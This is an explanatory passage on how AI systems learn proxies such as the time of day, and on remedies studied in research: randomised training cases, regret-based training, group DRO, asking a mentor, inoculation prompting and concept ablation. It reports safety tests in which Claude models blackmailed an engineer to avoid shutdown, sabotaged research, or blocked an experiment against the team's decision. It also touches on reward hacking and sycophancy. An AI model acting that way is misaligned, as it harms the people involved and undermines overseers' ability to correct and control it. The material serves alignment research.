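New distinguishing cases don't have to be as common as ordinary ones. On the earlier assumptions, the clock stops being the better guide once they make up more than 5% of the data. The company has 200. To reach a comfortable 10%, it would have to add n more, where

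(200 + n) / (10,000 + n) = 0.10

This gives about 889 conversations. An even split would take 9,600.

The company needs both kinds of distinguishing case. Suppose it added 9,600 tired users by day but no more rested users at night. The night conversations would still be with 4,900 tired users and 100 rested ones, so 98% of night users would be tired. The assistant would have to read the text by day but could go on suggesting rest to everybody at night.

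Shuffling the times among the existing conversations takes less work. Each of the four groups would then contain about 2,500 conversations, and the clock rule's score would fall from 98% to about 50%. But shuffling changes only the times. The 2,000 messages that began with "good evening" in the earlier example would still begin that way, and 1,960 of them would still come from tired users, so the assistant could learn to rely on the greeting instead of the hour.

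Removing the time altogether has a similar weakness, and it can also remove useful information. Suppose again that the assistant reads 95% of users correctly, while the clock is right 98% of the time among users like those in training. Without the clock, the assistant would make about 300 more mistakes per 10,000 of these users. Among the night-shift workers and people in other time zones, it would be right 95% of the time instead of 60%. If p is the share of users who come from this new group, the two approaches do equally well when

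0.98 − 0.38p = 0.95

so removing the hour is worthwhile once p is more than about 8%. Shuffling has the same cost for suggestions about rest, because the assistant learns that the hour is irrelevant to them. It does leave the assistant with a clock for other tasks, such as setting reminders.

### Coins in random places

Langosco and colleagues tested this remedy in CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level mostly ran past it when it was elsewhere. They trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, and tested them on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. They counted an agent as misgeneralising its goal if it reached the end without the coin, and as a capability failure if it died or got stuck.

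Agents misgeneralised much less often when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares reduced the error further. The agents normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% would be about 2,000.

The rest company also has 2% distinguishing cases, but that may not be enough, because it has only 200 of them and tiredness is presumably harder to recognise than a coin. The type of variation may matter too. Moving the cheese slightly around the corner did not stop the mouse from relying on the cheese's usual location, since heading for the corner remained a good strategy. A few cases that clearly separate two rules may help more than many that barely do, though the evidence for this is only suggestive because it compares two different games.

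### Training on the cases with most regret

Ordinary training gives a rare case little influence, because it counts every case equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that looks for the cases a system handles worst. It uses *regret*, which is the best score that any policy could get in a situation minus the score that the system can expect:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the situation (called a level in games), π is the system's policy, π′ is any possible policy, and V is the expected score. The best possible score in each of the company's conversations is 1, so the two assistants that tied at 98% in training have the following regrets.

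| | Clock rule | Intended rule with 2% misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Tired at night or rested by day | 0 | 0.02 |
| Tired by day or rested at night | 1 | 0.02 |
| Average over the training conversations | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Highest in any group | 1 | 0.02 |

Training on the average score cannot distinguish these assistants, but the highest regret separates them clearly. *Minimax expected regret* training therefore looks for the policy whose highest regret is lowest:

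min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

where Λ is any mix of situations.

During training, a program called the *adversary* chooses the levels with the most regret, and the agent trains on them. If the rest assistant followed the clock, the adversary would choose exhausted people at noon and wide-awake people at midnight. The clock rule would score zero on these cases, so the assistant would have to change. If it switched to suggesting rest only by day, the ordinary conversations would have the most regret and the adversary would choose them again. This resembles giving rare cases more weight, but nobody has to know beforehand which cases those are or what the proxy is.

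Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not work as well. If walls completely surround the cheese, the mouse scores zero whatever it does and learns nothing from training in that maze. Its regret there is also zero, because no policy could do better, so an adversary that selects mazes with high regret would not select that one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective prevents goal misgeneralisation under ideal conditions. A perfect policy has no regret anywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has at most ε regret on every mix of levels, including any mix that arises after training. For the rest assistant, an ε of 0.02 would mean a score within two points of the best possible, however the mix of users changed. Conversely, any policy that scores within ε of the best possible on every mix must meet the minimax standard.

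The proof applies only if training can include any level the agent will later meet, the reward is correct even in rare levels, and the agent can see everything relevant. Suppose two users send identical short messages, but only one is tired. Any reply will be wrong for one of them, so on an even mix of such users the regret can't fall below 0.5. Reducing regret below 0.5 for anyone else then doesn't improve the minimax objective, so an assistant could satisfy it while failing half of the clearly exhausted people who write by day. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective could solve this problem.

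### How well regret-based training worked

The researchers tested the idea in three maze games.

| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

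The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, they repeated the dish's position six times in the agent's input. This strengthened the proxy by making the dish easier to learn about than the cheese.

For ordinary training, the researchers drew levels at random from the fixed mix. For regret-based training, one version of the adversary stored the levels with the most regret and replayed them. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also made small random changes to these levels, such as adding a wall. They either calculated regret exactly, by working out the best route through each maze, or estimated it from the agent's results.

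Ordinary training avoided the error in Cheese on a Dish once about 1% of levels were distinguishing, but needed about 10% in the other two games. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did best and was robust in all three games at every share above zero, including 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

These thresholds differ, which makes it hard to give general advice. A share of 2% was enough for a large improvement in CoinRun, while Cheese in the Corner needed several times as much under ordinary training. Success was also a matter of degree. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, agents with better training methods or more distinguishing levels reached it in more positions, so a test with only a few positions could easily give the wrong impression.

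The regret-based methods still failed in some conditions. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret. The estimate was the agent's best result so far in a level minus its current average. If an agent always makes detours for useless keys, its best result is close to its average, so its estimated regret is close to zero even though its true regret is high. Calculating the true regret meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. The rest company would not have this difficulty, since its raters know the right reply to every message. Calculating true regret would be much harder for long tasks, such as running a research project, where nobody knows the best possible result.

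The adversary also worked less well when distinguishing levels were very rare. In the main experiments, it couldn't create any if the original mix had none, because its edits never moved the cheese away from the corner. In further experiments with edits that could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL prevented the error even when the original mix had none. All these results come from small mazes that a program can generate and score with little compute, so they don't show how well the method would work for a language model.

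### What Anthropic changed in Claude's training

Anthropic had to vary the contexts of a language model's safety training when good behaviour in chat failed to carry over to tasks with tools. In tests it published in 2025, models acting as agents in fictional companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time.

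*Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat without tools. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave it a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Its good behaviour apparently depended partly on the name used in its safety training.

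The researchers then trained versions of Sonnet 4 on different data and tested them in *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The three kinds of honeypot gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour.

| Further training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
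| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | About 10,000 transcripts, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and reasons for it | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The second row is surprising because the model saw thousands of examples of the right behaviour in scenarios very similar to the tests and still improved only a little. The researchers produced the better responses in the third row by giving the model extra instructions, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. These responses discussed the model's values more than those in the second row, which often just ignored the chance to misbehave. The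 results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

The advice data resembled the tests least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs but says that people who know the grid should choose the limit. Training on this dataset matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much data.

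Changing the context was not enough by itself, though. Claude drafted the prompts and responses for the advice data, then rewrote both. When the researchers skipped the prompt rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 2%, within the margin of error. It rose to 19% when they skipped the final response rewrite, which compared the responses with Claude's constitution. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the quality of the responses. Kutasov and colleagues think the responses worked because they taught ethical reasoning, but the rewrite may have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

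Training on scenarios like the tests also made the tests less informative. This training reduced blackmail but did not improve the models' results in a separate automated behaviour assessment, whereas training on the advice data did improve them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The rest company would have the same problem if it trained its assistant on the exact prompts in its crossed test.

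Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The later models' scores are stronger evidence because those models did not train on such scenarios.

### Adding tools that nobody needs

Another experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* comes closest to context randomisation. The researchers started with reinforcement learning in simple chats where a user made a harmful request, usually with no system prompt. They then added more varied system prompts and tool descriptions to some chats. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for the task.

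The model's behaviour in the honeypots improved faster with these additions, an effect Kutasov and colleagues call small but significant. Since they changed the system prompts and the tools together, the result doesn't show which mattered more. But it suggests that developers can broaden a behaviour by varying the context around it, without writing a new task for every setting. The rest company could include a calendar tool in some of its chats, even if no user asked for an appointment.

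The researchers also trained models on documents such as essays about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, instead of on chat transcripts. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, this improvement and the benefit of high-quality chat data both persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic designed the training, wrote most of the tests and evaluated its own models, so independent researchers would need to repeat the work to confirm the rates. Most experiments used its small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only certain scenarios and that the methods may work differently for other developers.

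### The contexts nobody thought of

The company can vary many features without covering every combination. If it sets ten two-valued features at random, independently of whether the user is tired, none of them will predict tiredness, even though there are 1,024 combinations and only about ten conversations for each. The assistant could still learn to rely on a feature the company didn't vary. For example, tired people may mostly write on their phones in bed, so short lines of text could become the new proxy.

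Regret-based training can expose a proxy that nobody has identified, but only through cases its generator can produce. The designers still have to decide what the generator can change.

New scenarios can reveal problems that earlier ones missed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such problems in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent in an AI laboratory objects to an experiment on another model's capacity for introspection, but the team overrules it. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in eight of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.7 in two, although they always told the team. All three had perfect scores on the blackmail test.

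These counts don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario until it produced interesting failures, partly by testing it on Opus 4.5. The sample is also small, and eight interventions in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 22% to 61%. It is unclear whether a gap in the training contexts caused the interventions, since the models may have given too much weight to another model's welfare for some other reason.

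### When synthetic cases look synthetic

Cases written by a language model have regularities of their own. In the appendix to *Teaching Claude Why*, the researchers complain that many generated system prompts began with "You are", and that generated users introduced themselves by name and wrote long, well-organised messages. Some prompts also claimed that the model had access to information it clearly lacked. The researchers asked Claude to fix these faults, and for another dataset they banned common names such as Chen, Johnson and Sarah.

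Such patterns could easily defeat the purpose of the new cases. Suppose the rest company adds 10,000 synthetic conversations, 2,500 in each of the four groups, to its 10,000 real ones. The synthetic users describe their tiredness so clearly that the assistant always reads them correctly, while it still misreads 5% of real users. The assistant could then learn to follow the text in tidy conversations and the clock in untidy ones.

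| Rule | Real conversations right | Synthetic conversations right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the text everywhere | 9,500 | 10,000 | 97.5% |
| Follow the text if tidy, the clock if untidy | 9,800 | 10,000 | 99% |

The second rule earns more reward, and it would leave the habit intact for real users. The developers might not notice, because the assistant would do perfectly on new synthetic tests. Shuffling the hours in the real conversations would remove the second rule's reward advantage. The clock would then match the right answer in only about 5,000 of them, and the rule's total would fall to about 75%.

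The company should also keep some of its 200 real distinguishing conversations out of training and use them for testing. If it held back 50 with tired users by day and 50 with rested users at night, each group would be large enough to reveal a strong habit. Because these conversations are real, quirks of synthetic writing could not explain the result.

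## What can be done when distinguishing cases are rare or missing?

The company may not be able to collect more conversations with tired users by day or rested users at night. It can still correct the habit if it has other information about the rule it wants. This could be the few labelled cases it already has, new conversations that nobody has rated, a person who can answer questions, or a description of the habit.

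### A few labelled cases

*Reweighting* makes each conversation in a small group count for more. To give all four groups equal influence, the company would count each of its 200 distinguishing conversations 49 times as heavily as an ordinary one (4,900 / 100). The table compares the clock rule with an assistant that ignores the hour and judges tiredness correctly from the text 95% of the time.

| | Clock rule | Signs of tiredness in the text |
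|---|---|---|
| Tired, night | 100% | 95% |
| Rested, day | 100% | 95% |
| Tired, day | 0% | 95% |
| Rested, night | 0% | 95% |
| Average, weighted as in training | 98% | 95% |
| Average, groups weighted equally | 50% | 95% |
| Worst group | 0% | 95% |

With equal weights, following the text earns far more reward than following the clock.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, trains a model to do as well as possible in whichever group it handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective in this form:

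min_θ max_g E_(x,y)∼P_g [ℓ(θ; (x, y))]

Here θ is the model's weights, g is a group, and P_g is the distribution of cases in that group. Each case has an input x and a correct answer y, ℓ measures the model's error, and E is the average over the group's cases. The objective resembles minimax regret, but people have to define the groups in advance.

Group DRO and equal weighting can favour different assistants. Suppose one assistant scores 100% in three groups and 60% in the fourth, while another scores 88% in all four. Equal weighting favours the first, which has the higher average (90%), but group DRO favours the second because its lowest group score is higher.

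Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets with misleading regularities. In Waterbirds, waterbirds usually appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed one on land. The CelebA task was to recognise hair colour, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs showed blond men. In MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, words such as "never" usually indicated a contradiction. The table shows test accuracy in the worst group.

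| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO alone made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training case, including the exceptions, so no group had much error left to reduce. Early stopping ends training before this happens, but it did not help without group DRO. Ordinary training with early stopping got only 6.7% right in the worst Waterbirds group. When both methods stopped early, group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to three points compared with ordinary training.

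The rest assistant could fail in the same way. If it memorised the 200 exceptions, it would make no errors in any training group but could still rely on the time of day with new users.

Training accuracy is also a less reliable guide to accuracy on new cases when a group is small. In one Waterbirds experiment, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding C/√n to each group's error, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the developers choose. For the company, this would add C/70 for each large group and seven times as much, C/10, for each small one.

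Repeating a few good examples can also make a model's responses worse. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained language models only on the 5% of examples that were free of an unwanted trait, repeating them until training was as long as it would have been on the full dataset. The quality of the models' responses fell substantially, and in some experiments many were unusable. The company would risk a similar drop in quality if it trained only on its 200 distinguishing conversations, repeated 50 times each.

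Heavy weights also magnify the effect of labelling mistakes. The raters in the example make none, but if they misjudged 1% of the tired night users as rested, 49 mislabelled conversations would join about 100 correctly labelled ones in the rested night group. About a third of that group would then train the model towards the wrong behaviour.

Both methods require the company to know which features define the groups. If it crossed six features to be safe, including tiredness and the hour, the 200 distinguishing conversations would be spread over 32 of the 64 groups, with about six in each.

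### New conversations without labels

Suppose the company's training data contain no distinguishing cases, but the company has 10,000 unrated conversations with the night-shift workers and people in other time zones. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method for this situation, called DivDis. In the first stage, a network learns several rules that all fit the labelled training data but disagree as much as possible on the unlabelled data. In the second, a person labels a few of those cases to show which rule is right.

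For the rest assistant, one rule might follow the hour and another the text. If the text rule is 95% accurate and the hour rule 60%, as before, they will disagree in about 4,100 of the 10,000 conversations, and the text rule will be right in about 93% of these. If a rater labels one randomly chosen disagreement, the label will therefore probably favour the text rule, and a majority vote over three labels raises the chance of this to about 98%.

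DivDis can select the intended rule only if the network has learned it. If the network learned one rule based on the hour and another based on the greeting "good evening", the rater would have to choose between two proxies. The new conversations must also include cases where the rules differ.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, used a related approach in the game where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Their agent, ACE, kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere but received no rewards there. It compared these levels with the training levels and formed two candidate rewards. The researchers then gave it one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, to select the right candidate. ACE went back for the coin in a situation where an ordinary agent got stuck.

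They also tested a "prudent" version that did not receive this bit and maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. Averaging makes sense when an agent can satisfy both, for instance by visiting two places in turn. It would not help the rest assistant with a tired user at noon, because suggesting rest satisfies one rule and saying nothing satisfies the other. Asking the user whether she is tired would be a better compromise.

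### A supervisor on call

When an agent is uncertain, it can also ask a supervisor what to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a theoretical agent that considers many possible models of how its human mentor behaves. The agent updates the probabilities of these models whenever the mentor acts, and is more likely to let the mentor decide if the mentor might earn much more reward than the agent would.

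Suppose a similar agent starts by assigning equal probability to the clock rule and the intended rule, and its training includes no cases that distinguish them. The two rules will still be equally probable after training, so the agent will be uncertain how to respond to a tired user at noon and will have a reason to ask.

A neural network that has learned only one rule may show no such uncertainty. If the assistant learned only the clock rule from the original 10,000 conversations, its confidence might be about 98% in every conversation, since the rule was right in 98% of the original ones. If the company told it to ask whenever its confidence fell below 90%, it would never ask.

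*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin at the far right could ask for help from an expert agent trained with the coin elsewhere. It asked when its move probabilities showed that it was uncertain. This help always improved its results, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked after it had run past the coin and reached the far wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. It was uncertain about the missing coin at the wall, after it had already made its mistake. A rest assistant like this might ask for help only after a user complained.

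The company could instead have the assistant ask the supervisor whenever the clock rule and the text rule disagree. This would mean 680 questions per 10,000 conversations with users like those in the original training data, and about 4,100 per 10,000 with the new users. If the supervisor always answered correctly, the only mistakes left with the new users would be the 200 cases where both rules were wrong. Accuracy would be 98%, compared with 95% for the text rule alone, but the supervisor would have to answer a question in 41% of conversations.

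An agent can ask less often if it learns from the answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies algorithms whose rate of asking falls towards zero. For example, an agent might ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million, reducing the rate from 1% to 0.1%. The theory assumes that an action chosen by the mentor who answers the questions is almost as good in a similar situation. This would be reasonable if "similar" meant that two users described similar tiredness, but not if it meant only that they wrote at a similar hour.

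### Requesting the unwanted habit during training

Sometimes developers have only a description of the habit they want to avoid. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove that instruction when people use the model. Developers more often wait until after training and instruct the model to avoid the behaviour, as OpenAI did when it told a model not to mention goblins.

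Two groups of researchers introduced the method independently in 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising to the model, so training changes its default language less.

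The experiment closest to the time-of-day habit comes from Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test reversed this pattern. Ordinary training made the model much less accurate on the reversed reviews. The best inoculation instruction told the model during training that ambiance was linked to high scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about an irrelevant topic, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

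The researchers also trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on arithmetic problems where the user's proposed answer was always right, so the rules "confirm correct answers" and "confirm every answer" worked equally well in training. Telling the model during training that the user was correct made it less likely to confirm wrong answers later. But small changes in wording mattered, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

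To predict which instructions will work, Wichers and colleagues propose an approximate formula:

T_after − T_before = k × (T* − T_prompted)

T measures how strongly the model shows the unwanted trait. T_before and T_after are its levels before and after training, measured without the instruction. T* is the level ordinary training would produce, and T_prompted is the level the instruction produces in the untrained model. k is the share of the change that carries over once the developers remove the instruction. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

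Suppose the rest assistant's reliance on the clock is 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 before training, and ordinary training would raise it to 90. If an instruction already raises it to 80 and k is 1, training adds only 10 points to the original 10, so the final level is 20. With a weak instruction that raises it only to 30, the final level would be 70. In four of the five cases the researchers examined, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the trait before training and how well the instruction worked was at least 0.57. The exception was a model that did not follow the instructions.

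When Wichers and colleagues tried to teach a model empathy while inoculating it against playfulness, it didn't learn empathy either, apparently because playful replies also tended to be empathetic. The rest assistant could have the same problem. Following "suggest rest after 22:00" would produce almost every correct suggestion in the company's data, so the assistant might learn very little about suggesting rest to anyone. The company might do better with an instruction such as "most people who write at night are tired", which describes the link without dictating the reply. In the restaurant experiment, describing the link worked better than telling the model how to score the reviews.

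### Does inoculation hold up?

Later studies confirm that inoculation can reduce an unwanted trait, but their results differ on how selective and complete the effect is. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation instruction reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% of answers to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a 75–90% reduction in a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

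Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, re-examined seven experiments from the two original papers. They found that an irrelevant training prompt sometimes suppressed a trait too, because the model learned to show the trait only with that prompt. Inoculation instructions also often suppressed wanted traits. Replacing one fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings usually restored the wanted trait, but in most experiments it also brought back some of the unwanted one. Each result comes from one training run, so individual figures are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that part of the original effect came from using different prompts in training and testing.

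Technical details may explain some of the disagreement. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppressed accompanying traits more strongly when training covered the whole conversation instead of only the assistant's replies.

A trait that disappears from ordinary tests can still return under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same format as the 90 answers. When the researchers trained models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and then removed it for testing, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. When they put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected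 characters", also often brought the persona back. By analogy, telling an inoculated rest assistant to ignore the time might revive the clock rule.

The effect varies with the training data and the instruction. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the exact training instruction, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned when it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's. Benign and opposite instructions no longer triggered any misalignment in the version trained on its own answers, but similar training did not reliably help other models.

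Suppressing a habit may not teach the right behaviour either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation rarely led models to correct the user's mistake on a version of the arithmetic task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts. An inoculated rest assistant might likewise stop pestering rested people at night but still not help tired people by day.

A few clean examples can make inoculation more selective. In six experiments, Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave the inoculation instruction only to training examples that contained the unwanted trait. They gave varied ordinary prompts to the clean 5%, which they repeated until it made up 25% of training. Compared with inoculating every example, this reduced the unwanted trait under other prompts in all six experiments and preserved more of the wanted trait on average. It also did better than inoculation that used the same repetition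 but no ordinary prompts. Treating examples with the trait as clean made the results substantially worse, but inoculating clean examples did little harm, so it is safer to leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

The company could use its 200 distinguishing conversations in this way, repeating each about 12 times to fill a quarter of a 10,000-conversation training run. The comparison is imperfect because a reader can see capitals or bad medical advice in a single answer, but can't tell from a single suggestion to rest at 23:00 whether the assistant followed the hour or the text.

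Other researchers have tried to stop prompts from bringing a trait back. Gautam and Shah (2026) report in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* that further training for consistent behaviour across prompts reduces the problem. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English instruction with an artificial word that the model learns from about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. The developers remove this word from the model before release, so users cannot type it.

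### Removing a concept during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks a concept inside the network instead of requesting the habit. Researchers first find one or more directions in the model's internal activity that represent the concept. During training, they remove the part of the activity along those directions, so the model has to learn the task without the concept. They no longer remove it when people use the model.

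For a single direction v of length 1, the calculation is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where h is the original activity, h · v is how far it extends along v, and h′ is what remains. In an example with only two numbers, suppose v = (1, 0) represents night. Activity of (3, 4) would become (0, 4), and the assistant would have to base its suggestions on the second number.

Removing the night direction leaves tiredness intact only if the model represents the two separately. Suppose night is the direction (1, 0) and tiredness is (0.6, 0.8), because the model's training text often mentions them together. Removing night leaves (0, 0.8), so the tiredness signal is 20% weaker. The model might also represent the hour in places the researchers did not find, as the maze network apparently did with the cheese.

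*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several others in nine experiments. On average, the method was worse than inoculation prompting at removing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. It did slightly better in three experiments where an instruction could not reliably produce the unwanted trait, for example because the model refused to write hate speech.

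The researchers' own method uses an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they train to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it while the model learns the main task and then discard it. The simplest version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait and left no unexpected triggers in the three experiments where the researchers checked for them, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting. The averages have wide margins of error, so the ranking of methods could change in other tasks. None of the nine experiments involved a proxy like the clock, for which the unwanted rule and the wanted one produce the same replies in training.

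### Why some outside information is necessary

Suppose two companies have identical training data, with 5,000 tired users at night who should get a suggestion and 5,000 rested users by day who should not. The first company wants to help tired people, while the second wants to remind everyone to go to bed at night. A learning method that receives only these conversations cannot determine which goal is intended, because the data fit both equally well.

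If the resulting assistant suggests rest to a tired user at noon with probability p, it does what the first company wants with probability p and what the second wants with probability 1 − p, so at least one company will get the wrong reply at least half the time. This is true of every method, however large the network and however many similar conversations the companies add. A method can favour the first company only through an assumption that is wrong for the second, such as a built-in preference for learning from text.

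Unrated conversations with night-shift workers would show where the two rules disagree, but both companies could have the same conversations, so somebody would still have to say which rule is right. For inoculation prompting and concept ablation, the developers provide this information when they name the habit or concept to suppress. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that inoculation requires knowing the unwanted behaviour before training.

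A developer may need only a little extra information. One correct label for a tired user at noon is enough to distinguish the two companies. Choosing among eight equally plausible rules would take at least three yes-or-no answers, because two answers can distinguish only four possibilities. Even then, the developer would find the intended rule only if it was among the eight.
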